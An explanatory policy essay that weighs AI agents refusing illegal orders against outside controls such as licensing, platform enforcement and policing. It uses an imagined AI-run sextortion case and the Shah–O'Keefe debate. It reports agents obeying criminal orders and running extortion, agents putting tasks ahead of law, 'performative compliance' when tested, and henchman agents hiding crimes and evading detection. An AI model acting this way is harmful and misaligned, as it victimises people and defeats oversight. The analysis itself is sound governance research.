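# Institutional alternatives to AI agents that refuse illegal orders

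## What is the disagreement about?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using computers. It can browse the web, run software, open accounts, send messages and move money, whereas a chatbot only produces text. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. Most principals want ordinary work done, but some will order crimes, and developers and lawmakers have to decide what should happen then. They could have agents built to refuse such orders, or they could leave agents obedient and rely on other organisations, such as AI companies, banks and the police, to stop the crimes or catch whoever ordered them.

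*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article that argues for refusal, illustrates the problem with an imagined extortion in 2028. A gang orders an AI agent to pose as a human in a chat server for cryptocurrency enthusiasts, find members who have just made large gains, and extort them. Kendall, who is 16, posts a screenshot showing that his $1,000 stake in a coin is now worth over $100,000. The agent uses data from commercial brokers to find the real name behind an email address he once posted. It gathers contact details for hundreds of his relatives and classmates, and makes fake pornographic images of him from his social media pictures. It emails him the images and threatens to send them to all of these contacts unless he hands over 90 percent of his coins within 24 hours. Kendall sends $90,000, which the agent passes to the gang through a mixer,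 a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from.

Apart from the use of an AI agent, this is a common crime. Britain's National Crime Agency describes it in *Financially Motivated Sexual Extortion (Sextortion)* as a form of online blackmail, and as child sexual abuse when the victim is under 18. According to CyberScoop, the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 of them to the US centre for missing and exploited children. The use of an agent is no longer far-fetched. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it assessed to be the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish, as Biometric Update reported in *AI agents can now convince themselves to run complex extortion operations*. That was a ransomware attack and involved no sexual images, but the division of labour between criminal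 and machine was much the same.

### Refusal, obedience and the "AI henchman"

Suppose the agent refuses as soon as it reads the gang's order. It never contacts Kendall, no images exist, and nobody outside had to notice anything. But the gang is still at large and has lost very little time. It can reword the order, split it into tasks that each look innocent, or switch to a model that will comply. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found that some models refused illegal orders from a simulated chief executive every time, while others always complied.

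If the agent obeys instead, Kendall's safety depends on whether somebody else notices and acts within a day or so. The AI company might spot the misuse, or a cryptocurrency exchange might hold the transfer. Failing that, the police might trace the gang afterwards.

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, would produce the obedient kind of agent if it succeeded. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers motive but not competence, so an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), and the name is still in use. The definition doesn't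 restrict what H may want, so an intent-aligned agent operated by the gang would try to extort Kendall.

O'Keefe and colleagues draw that conclusion and still want intent alignment, because it keeps agents under human control. They also stress that nobody yet knows how to guarantee intent alignment, so even a law-abiding principal's agent might break the law. They propose adding a side constraint. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal but refuses illegal actions, even when the principal orders them. They contrast it with the "AI henchman", an equally loyal agent that obeys the law only when doing so serves the principal.

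A henchman would avoid crimes that are easy to detect and trace to its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because the time saved by speeding is not worth risking a police search of the car. In effect, a henchman weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty, discounted by the chance of getting caught. For example, if capture would cost a gang the equivalent of $1 million, a $90,000 extortion is worthwhile whenever the chance of capture is below 9 percent. Outside controls can raise that chance and so deter a henchman from more crimes, whereas a law-following agent would refuse to commit them whatever the chance of getting caught.

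Alignment researchers who prefer outside controls, such as Rohin Shah, want an agent that does what its principal wants and a legal system that deters people from ordering crimes. But when the principal is a criminal, such an agent is hard to tell apart from a henchman, and everyone else is left to stop the crime.

### What the law-following proposal covers

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents follow foundational law, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), rather than every law. They are open to agents running some legal risk where the law is unclear. They think the case is strongest where agents stand in for government officials or otherwise exercise state power, since legal immunities often shield officials and the state from lawsuits after the fact. In their second vignette, for example, a president orders military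 agents to murder an election rival. They are unsure when the law should require law-following agents in other settings. Kendall's extortionists are private criminals, so that vignette is one of the cases the article leaves open.

They present refusal as a complement to liability, meaning the rules that make people pay for harm they or their agents cause, rather than a replacement for it. They argue that liability alone might fall short because lawless behaviour by a capable agent may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and a company may lack the assets to pay a judgment.

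The proposal also needs institutions of its own, because the gang has no reason to choose an agent that will refuse its orders. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for henchmen if the market offers them, so somebody has to keep henchmen out of the gang's hands. The article considers legal duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts the agent into use. In Kendall's case the gang is both deployer and principal, but a bank that runs an agent for its customers is only the deployer when a customer gives the orders. For high-stakes settings, the article suggests requiring agents to pass a test of law-following before anyone may deploy them. More speculatively, it raises the idea of computer chips that support only certified agents.

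The two camps overlap a good deal. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) distinguish "legal alignment", which builds law into the design and operation of AI systems, from regulation of the people and companies around those systems. They hold that the two can support each other, and they describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches can build on. The two camps still disagree about whether an agent should ever refuse an illegal order from its principal, and about how much crime would go unprevented if it never did.

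Institutional alternatives also have a drawback, because identity checks and stored records burden every customer, and nearly all of those customers are doing nothing wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a state were confident that private agents obeyed the law, it would have less reason to investigate their owners.

### Where outside controls could act

Institutional controls are measures that organisations outside the agent take against crime. Criminologists use "crime script" analysis to break an offence into steps, which helps show where these controls could work. *Minor‐focused sextortion by adult strangers* applies this method to news reports and court documents. It divides the offence into preparation, entry, instrumental actions, commission and exit, with preventive measures for each stage. Those offenders wanted sexual material and the gang wants money, but Kendall's case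 can be divided into similar stages.

**Getting a model.** If the gang rents its model from an AI company, the company can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the customer is, and how risky, before and during service. A licensing rule would forbid anyone to deploy certain agents without permission from an authority, which could refuse or withdraw it. Both controls work only if the law can reach the seller or deployer. The gang can avoid dealing with an AI company by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

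**Opening accounts.** The agent needs access to the chat server, an anonymous email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. In a larger operation it might also need a rented server and a domain name. The chat service could require an agent identifier, a record attached to a running agent that lists what it is and who is responsible for it. Identity binding goes further by linking the agent or its actions to an authenticated person or company. The chat platform's terms of service already prohibited the agent from being in the server, but that did not protect Kendall.

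**Reaching the victim.** While the agent is profiling Kendall and making the images, it keeps sending requests to its model. If those requests go through a provider's servers, the provider can use platform enforcement, which means detecting misuse of its service and restricting or banning the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators detect and review suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve their defences.

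Time is short at this stage. Offenders often engage their targets, generally teenage boys, over minutes to hours, according to WeProtect's *A web of deceit* (2024). They may also move the conversation from a social network to an end-to-end encrypted app, as British police describe in Report Fraud's *Sextortion*. The network can then no longer follow it. Kendall's extortionist moves even faster, using fake images instead of the usual flirtation, so the first private message Kendall gets is the threat.

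**Moving the money.** The control here is a gatekeeper, an intermediary such as a bank or web host that can block wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. An exchange that holds Kendall's coins could delay an unusual transfer, and another could refuse to turn coins from a mixer into ordinary money. This gets harder as more intermediaries have to cooperate. *Online sextortion*, a study of a decade of community reports, found that offenders' payment demands once ran through a few key providers but are spreading across more of them.

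**Investigation.** If Kendall goes to the police, they will want an audit log, a record of the agent's instructions and actions kept for others to inspect later. Records from outside the agent matter more than they would with a human accomplice. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman has no selfish reason to trade evidence for a plea bargain, could have its memory erased, and can work across borders behind layers of software that hide identity.

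### Preventing, identifying and deterring

People who ask whether a control "works" may mean whether it prevents a crime, identifies the criminal afterwards, or deters future crimes. A control can do well at one of these and badly at the others.

Whether a safeguard prevents a crime depends partly on which crime one means. O'Keefe and colleagues identify several in Kendall's case. Making the images is a federal offence because he is a minor, sending the threat is extortion, and using the mixer is money laundering. An exchange that freezes the transfer saves him $90,000, but by then the gang has committed the first two crimes, whereas an AI agent that refuses at the outset does so before any of them.

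A control can come after harm has been done, as a case from August 2025 shows. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Warns of 'Sophisticated' Cybercrime Via Claude LLM*. The tool harvested credentials, advised on which data to target and wrote ransom notes, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. Anthropic banned the accounts once it discovered the crimes, and built a new screening tool. The agent had not refused, and the ban could only prevent further misuse of those accounts. In the threat report that disclosed the case, Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards generally effective but conceded that criminals continually look for ways around them. A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering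 misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations disrupted by the company between December 2025 and August 2026, which may also have had victims before they were disrupted.

Offenders can be identified even when prevention has failed completely. In September 2026 police in Ghaziabad, India, alleged that four members of a gang had recorded a man living in Canada during a video call, made sexually explicit AI videos of him and demanded $50,000. The victim reported the demand, and police said they found such videos on the suspects' phones, according to the AI Incident Database's *Sextortionists* page. Audit logs and identity binding would help mostly after the demand has been sent. Refusal doesn't help identify or deter offenders unless someone records the refused order and passes it on. A gang that risks only a refusal can keep asking until an agent complies.

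Deterring offenders is harder than identifying them, because they have to expect both to be found and to face consequences. NDTV reported in *Delhi Man Poses As Recruiter, Uses AI To Blackmail Women, Arrested* that police used digital evidence to track down a man who, they allege, posed as a recruiter and blackmailed women with AI-altered images. He had already been arrested in two earlier cases involving extortion, sexual harassment and stalking. If the allegations are true, he blackmailed the women even though the police already knew who he was. But one suspect is weak evidence about offenders in general, and crime reports don't include the people whom an arrest did deter.

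## Why do some alignment researchers prefer law enforcement to an agent that refuses?

Some alignment researchers think that the threat of punishment already stops most people from ordering crimes, and that police could use AI to keep that threat credible. Rohin Shah made this argument in an exchange with Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who later became first author of the 2025 article on law-following AI. They were commenting on a question Michael St. Jules had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Law-Following AI 1*, the first post in a later series supporting law-following agents, dates the question to 2 February 2020.

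St. Jules asked what would go wrong if programmers wrote legal limits into an AI system's objective, for example by permitting only actions with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking any law. The discussion soon turned to whether such limits were needed at all. O'Keefe favoured them even for an AI system that already did what its owner wanted. He argued that organisations should remain subject to the law when AI agents act for them, and that owners of powerful AI should not be able to escape earlier deals. He also didn't want to rely on owners' incentives when an agent could hide its actions or motives.

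Shah shared these aims, and granted that guaranteeing that agents follow the law would probably be better than enforcement, all else being equal. But he thought such a guarantee would be very hard to build and would add little, because enforcement supplies most of the benefit and countries already have it. His argument assumes that researchers have solved intent alignment. If the law then holds the owner responsible for the agent's crimes, an agent that serves its owner has a reason not to commit them.

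### How hard is a law-following agent to build?

Shah compared the task to making teenagers law-abiding. One could rewire a teenager's brain so that a neuron reliably detected lawbreaking and blocked the action, or one could explain the laws and give the teenager incentives to follow them. Shah thought the AI equivalent of rewiring was extremely difficult. He was much happier with AI systems that learn about the law by reading it, and he suspected that the researchers who had encouraged O'Keefe were picturing those. The objection that a law-following agent is hard to build therefore applied mainly to a hardwired guarantee. Shah's main argument against an agent that reads the law and learns in training not to break it was that a principal could easily replace the agent.

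The language model that Shah mentioned in the exchange was GPT-2, and models have since become far better at legal work. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues cited GPT-4's results on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time. It recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time, but an agent with a search tool can look up a statute.

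An agent wouldn't have to settle every legal question alone. In the design sketched in *Law-Following AI 1*, an agent that is unsure whether an action is legal consults a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The Counselor estimates how a fair legal dispute over the action would end if everyone knew all the relevant facts. A henchman would care instead about how a real dispute would end, given what the police were likely to find out. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent predicting a court's decision must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. They have no settled answer for rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely to come before a court.

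However, a model can know the law and still break it. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 600 harmless-looking requests in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection. The models could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers checked their actions against EU law. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3 percent of trials and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws, with instructions to comply, made a negligible difference. These models are now old, and nobody in the test ordered a crime, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would respond to Kendall's extortionists. But the problem persisted in *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a test based on US copyright law, where agents tended to put completing the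 task ahead of staying within the law.

Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the hard part is getting an agent to internalise any constraint, legal or ethical. An agent might recognise that it is being tested, obey the law during the test, and break it once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Another worry is that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes, but training it on the spirit of the law would require it to make the contested value judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

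These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can build a reliable law-following agent today. They support Shah's argument less, because he assumes that alignment is solved. If developers could reliably give an agent any goal, they could give it the goal of serving its principal within the law. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), observes that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would let governments regulate models to "fuzzy specifications". The law is one such specification. On Shah's assumption, then, his only remaining argument is that law-following would add little.

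### The chauffeur who won't speed

O'Keefe pointed out that AI police would need a way to tell whether an agent's behaviour was legal. If researchers had to develop that anyway, he saw no reason to leave it out of the agent. Shah agreed that this would be better if every agent had it, but said a principal could switch to an agent without it. He imagined a chauffeur who refuses to exceed the speed limit in a country where the police only stop drivers going at least 10 miles per hour over it. The passenger fires the chauffeur and hires one who will speed.

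This is a powerful argument for a crime like the extortion of Kendall. If every agent the gang tries has a 95 percent chance of refusing, and the attempts are independent, the gang has about a 64 percent chance of finding one that complies within 20 attempts. Real criminals may need fewer attempts, since some models always complied in the simulated chief executive test described earlier. A gang that knows of such a model can start with it, or it can download an open-weight model and run it privately.

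Refusal can still prevent some crimes even if not every agent refuses. Looking for another agent takes time, and the replacement may be less capable or more expensive. Each refused request may also leave a record with an AI company. A professional gang would put up with all this for $90,000, but someone who impulsively decides to harass a former partner might not. The benefit of refusal therefore depends on how many obedient agents are available and how hard they are to get. Neither Shah nor O'Keefe had figures for this in 2020.

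In Shah's example, the passenger can get away with replacing the chauffeur because the police don't enforce the posted limit within the 10-mile margin. If they fined every speeding driver, the passenger would have a reason to keep a chauffeur who obeyed it. Demand for agents willing to break the law would therefore be greatest where enforcement is weakest, which is also where Shah's alternative, law enforcement, does least. This may not matter much for driving slightly too fast, but it matters a great deal for sextortion by offenders in another country.

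Disobedient agents would have customers besides criminals. O'Keefe and colleagues write that every built-in legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals", and that many ordinary people might not mind an agent that broke the law for them in small ways. They suggest that rules imposed in advance might be better applied to AI developers than to users, because developers are far more concentrated and can absorb compliance costs more easily. Refusal would then still need law enforcement, but the police or a regulator would watch a limited number of companies instead of everyone who might order a crime. This works only if criminals cannot get an agent from anyone else.

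### Could police with AI keep up?

Shah proposed giving powerful AI to the police and the courts to counter criminals who have it. He expected this AI to be better than human officers at probing what an agent had done, inferring its motives and detecting bad behaviour. Investigators would also have an advantage because the law could give AI systems fewer rights than human suspects, and developers could make the systems more transparent than human minds.

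O'Keefe expected agents to hide their actions better than humans could. Owners would then have little reason to supervise their agents closely. Owners could tacitly let an agent break the law for them at little risk, because the police could seldom prove anything.

He also argued that enforcement works partly because human subordinates fear being punished themselves. An employee who commits a crime for an employer can go to prison. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so its only reason for caution is the danger to its principal. Shah replied that punishing the principal would be enough, since an aligned agent would take that danger into account. He didn't particularly object to penalizing the agent itself, but thought it unnecessary once alignment was solved.

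A rough calculation shows how much an AI agent's lack of fear of punishment could weaken deterrence. Take the gang from the earlier example, which stands to gain $90,000 and would lose the equivalent of $1 million if caught. Suppose it needs a human accomplice who would lose the equivalent of $500,000, and that the police would catch either both of them or neither. The accomplice will want enough pay to cover that risk, so the crime is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below 6 percent, because $90,000 is 6 percent of their combined loss of $1.5 million. An AI agent needs no such payment, so the threshold rises to 9 percent. To deter the gang, the police would have to raise the chance of capture by half, even if the agent were no better than a human at hiding evidence.

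The figures are invented, but they make the disagreement more precise. Shah is right only if AI helps the police catch principals enough to outweigh both the loss of the accomplice's fear and the agent's skill at hiding. He gave reasons to expect this and O'Keefe gave reasons to expect the opposite, but neither had evidence about how large the effects would be.

O'Keefe also worried about an arms race in which police build better detectors and agents get better at evading them. An agent that refused to break the law would have no need to evade detection. Shah pointed out that criminals already keep finding new ways to hide things, and that AI could help police keep up. Shah and colleagues also note that refusal leads to a similar arms race, because developers who train models to refuse harmful requests must also make them resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that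 training. The prospect of an arms race is therefore a weak reason to choose either approach. It matters more who gets the best systems first, and some commentators would give them to law enforcement before criminals can obtain them.

Shah's argument for enforcement assumes that alignment has been solved, and he did not offer enforcement as a way to solve it. If alignment remains unsolved, the police can't rely on their AI to catch AI-enabled criminals, because it may not be aligned with the police. This condition is perhaps too strict, since software that flags suspicious payments for a human investigator can be useful without being an aligned agent. But it does apply to the police AI Shah had in mind, which would investigate other agents and work out their motives. The case for enforcement therefore depends on the same unsolved technical problem as the case for refusal.

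St. Jules asked whether catching someone after the crime would be good enough if the crime threatened human survival. Shah answered that enforcement also deters crime, and that even people with no qualms about murder usually refrain for fear of the penalty. That reply assumes the offender expects to be around for the punishment and cares about it. St. Jules then raised the case of owners whose weapons put them beyond the reach of the law. Shah said he would prefer limits built into the AI if enforcement really were impossible and the owners were hostile to everyone else, though he would have bet against both assumptions. He gave such limits about a 5 percent chance of working, against roughly zero for explanation and incentives, but said he had made the numbers up.

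### What punishment after the fact leaves out

Holding owners accountable is simplest when they ordered the crime. Kendall's extortionists are guilty because of what they told the agent to do, and the difficulty is finding them. An owner's responsibility is less clear if they ask an agent to make money and it turns to extortion unprompted. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a henchman might conceal its crimes from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

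Courts could make such an owner pay under respondeat superior, the doctrine that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the doctrine applies only when the employee has committed a tort. The law currently imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking an agent has no duty to breach. A court could ask instead whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law, but that comparison works less well when the agent has copied itself or dealt with hundreds of people at once. O'Keefe would rather give agents legal duties of their own, without necessarily giving them rights.

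If an owner's liability depends on whether the agent acted unlawfully, Shah's alternative still requires somebody to work out how the law applies to the agent's behaviour. Legislators could avoid the question by making owners pay for certain kinds of harm regardless of whether the agent broke any duty. Owners who had no money or couldn't be identified would still escape paying.

A court order may also fail to stop an agent. Suppose a judge orders a principal to tell an agent to stop. An agent that tries to do what its principal really wants may recognise that the instruction was given under pressure, and carry on. The principal can then tell the court that the agent won't obey. People accused of defying a court order can ordinarily defend themselves by proving that they couldn't comply, so judges might have to narrow that defence for people who deploy such agents.

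Besides refusal, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss negligence suits, punitive damages against developers who recklessly fail to make an agent law-following, and civil penalties for violations that cause no harm. They note that the law regulates driving in advance through licences as well as afterwards through lawsuits. They object to relying mainly on sanctions where the stakes are high, and worry most about cases where officials or the state have legal immunity.

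They illustrate this with a prison. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden makes an example of him by sending the pharmacy a forged doctor's note to stop the medicine, and his sight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages even though the prisoner can't sue it directly. But if the warden is an AI agent, it isn't a "person" whom he can sue under that statute. The state is still immune, and the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, so the prisoner has nobody to sue for the same injury.

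Legislators could close part of this gap. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest that Congress create a new right to sue the federal government over harm done by AI henchmen under its control. But damages would not restore the prisoner's sight, which the warden would have saved by refusing to forge the note. The chauffeur argument is also weaker here than in Kendall's case, because a legislature can decide which agents a prison may use. If it allowed only law-following agents, the prison's managers would have to break or change that rule to replace the warden with an agent that would follow illegal orders.

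O'Keefe and colleagues hesitate to extend such rules to private users, partly because requiring official approval for every private agent could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder rule might require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. This leaves private crimes like the extortion of Kendall largely to the enforcement that Shah favoured.

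### Shah's position in 2025

Shah had meanwhile come to support training models to refuse harmful requests. He and his colleagues recommend this, alongside other defences, in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, of which he is the first-named author. Developers would monitor how people use their models, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users and guard the models against theft. Society would also use AI to protect itself, for example by quickly patching security holes in critical infrastructure.

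The plan doesn't settle the 2020 argument, because it covers only harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, not the extortion of one teenager. The models would also base refusals on whether a request is dangerous, not on whether it is legal, so developers wouldn't have to teach them all of criminal law. But Shah and colleagues' reason for acting in advance bears directly on St. Jules's question. They write that society cannot wait to see such severe harms happen before deciding how to prevent them.

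## What could a licence to deploy AI agents prevent?

Licensing can act earlier than most outside controls, because an authority can reject an applicant or keep a model off the market before anyone orders an agent to commit a crime. But an extortion gang is unlikely to apply for a licence, so how much licensing could help Kendall depends mainly on who else would need one.

### How a licence works

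Driving licences show the usual parts of a licensing system. A learner has to pass a test. After that, the driver must follow the rules of the road, the police can stop the car to check, and a court can take the licence away. Driving without a licence is an offence even if nobody gets hurt.

Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting a bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, that would treat AI companies in much the same way. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would decide what counts as advanced and would have complete access to the companies' data centres and software. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could face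 a ten-year ban from the industry.

An offence of operating without a licence could help the police even against a gang that ignores the licensing system. A prosecutor has to connect Kendall's extortionists to the threat to convict them of extortion, but finding the agent on their computer might be enough to convict them of running it without a licence. In the earlier example, the gang stood to gain $90,000 and would lose the equivalent of $1 million if caught. If the police could prove extortion in only 5 percent of such cases, the gang's expected loss would be $50,000, which is less than its gain. If they could prove unlicensed operation in another 5 percent, and the penalty were as heavy, the expected loss would be $100,000, which is more than the gain. The police would still have to find the gang, though, and legislators might not want to punish operating without a licence as severely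 as extortion.

Inspection and revocation deter people who have something to lose. Suppose a company makes $2 million a year from renting out agents and could make another $90,000 by serving customers it suspects of crimes. If an inspector has a 10 percent chance of noticing, and the regulator would then close the business for a year, the company's expected loss is about $200,000, so it would do better to turn those customers away. A front company with no honest customers would lose only the cost of setting up another one. Inspection should therefore be better at stopping legitimate businesses from helping criminals than at stopping criminals who run their own agents. American schemes for licensing AI are either a few months old or still bills, so nobody can yet measure how much crime they would prevent.

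### Who would need the licence?

O'Keefe and colleagues draft sample duties for those who develop, deploy, possess or use AI agents. Developers would have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law. Deployers would be strictly liable if an agent turned out not to be law-following, so a court could hold them responsible without proof of fault. People who possess or use such an agent would break the law only if they did so knowingly, which protects a customer whom the seller misled. The sample duties don't include a licence requirement, but a legislature could require a licence for any of the four activities, and each choice could prevent different crimes.

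**Developers.** A licence for developers is best suited to preventing crimes that require an unusually capable model. The current American debate began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. A regulator who can delay the release of such a model gives network defenders time to prepare. But the extortion of Kendall needed only an image generator, some purchased data and a persuasive email. A regulator who examined only the most capable models might never look at the one the gang used.

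The bills make this gap explicit. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A gang would have to repeat the extortion of Kendall more than 11,000 times to take $1 billion, and each extortion would be a separate incident.

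**Deployers.** A licence for deployers could help prevent ordinary crime, because the authority could make a company screen its customers, keep records and shut down agents that break the law. It would be most useful when criminals depend on somebody else's service. Kendall's extortionists deployed the agent themselves, so they would just operate without a licence. But a government body, such as a prison that deploys an AI warden, can't hide from the licensing authority, which is one reason to test agents before they take such jobs. A licensed company or agency may still commit crimes itself, and the licence would then make it look respectable.

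Licensing users would let an authority bar known offenders. A court could have suspended the Delhi blackmail suspect's licence after his first arrest. But a suspended user can borrow someone else's account, and a first offender has no record. Licensing would also place a heavy burden on everyone else. If one applicant in 10,000 planned a crime, the authority would have to process 9,999 harmless applications to have a chance of stopping that one.

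**Agents.** Some legal scholars would give permissions to the agent itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It would act through a secure digital certificate, and the law would disregard anything an agent did without it. An uncertified agent therefore could not make a binding contract for the company or sell its assets. An A-corp that harmed someone could lose the money and computing power that its agents need, which gives them a reason to behave even if they don't care about the law. An AI henchman has the same reason to behave, and that reason weakens as the chance of getting caught falls.

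Kendall's extortionists could have done most of what they did without a certificate, because a threat frightens its victim whether or not the law recognises the sender. They would need one only if someone else required it, for example if cryptocurrency exchanges refused to deal with uncertified agents. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they turn to legal mandates.

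In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against the applicable rules as it happens, rather than in a yearly licence inspection, and the agent's authority could be revoked. They list participants outside the framework among its limits and leave testing it in practice as an open question.

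### American law at the end of 2026

Formally, an American company needed no federal licence to release an AI model in early December 2026. President Trump had repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and his own order of June 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes a framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

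The government's next steps looked much like licensing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Claude models off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The threat of losing its own product had apparently persuaded OpenAI to wait. A twelve-day delay can give network defenders a head start, but it doesn't stop a gang from renting the model after the wider launch.

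According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finalised its framework in August but was still keeping it secret on 13 October. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models it covered. Its legal basis was also weak. Just Security, a legal journal, argued in June that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit scheme unless Congress had passed a law to support it.

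Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical safety controls by 31 December. They were to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January, and would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. These promises resemble the continuing duties and inspections of a licence, but a company that breaks them does not lose permission to deploy AI agents, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

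*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would instead license the inspectors, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Ban Superintelligence Act would require permits at an earlier stage than the MONITOR Act.

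| Bill | What a company would need | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model that meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk | Independent verifiers with a government licence |
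| Ban Superintelligence Act | A permit to work on "advanced" AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability would apply more readily to an agent that turned to extortion unprompted than to one that followed a gang's instructions. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

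None of the three bills they compare would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have overridden those laws, given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The laws at stake are those of California, New York and Illinois, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States can also sue, and Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

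### Objections

Whoever grants licences gains power over the companies that need them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise expects any choke point to become a political tool, however good the intentions behind it. The two groups have very different politics, so their shared worry probably reflects more than partisan dislike of the current president.

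They disagree about the remedy. The institute would keep testing voluntary. Leading companies already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, and the institute favours a proposal for them to submit any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks ahead. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected to the June decision partly because officials had used no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Published criteria and a right of appeal would answer that complaint, but would not help much if a company feared retaliation in its other dealings with the government.

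Licensing also costs small companies more per customer. If approval took $5 million of testing and legal work, it would add $50 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and 5 cents for one with 100 million. Large companies could therefore come to like a rule they had first opposed. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act covers only developers above certain levels of computing power, revenue and spending, and its regulator could raise those levels later. But criminals can still get agents from the exempt companies, and even a cheaply developed agent can write a threatening email.

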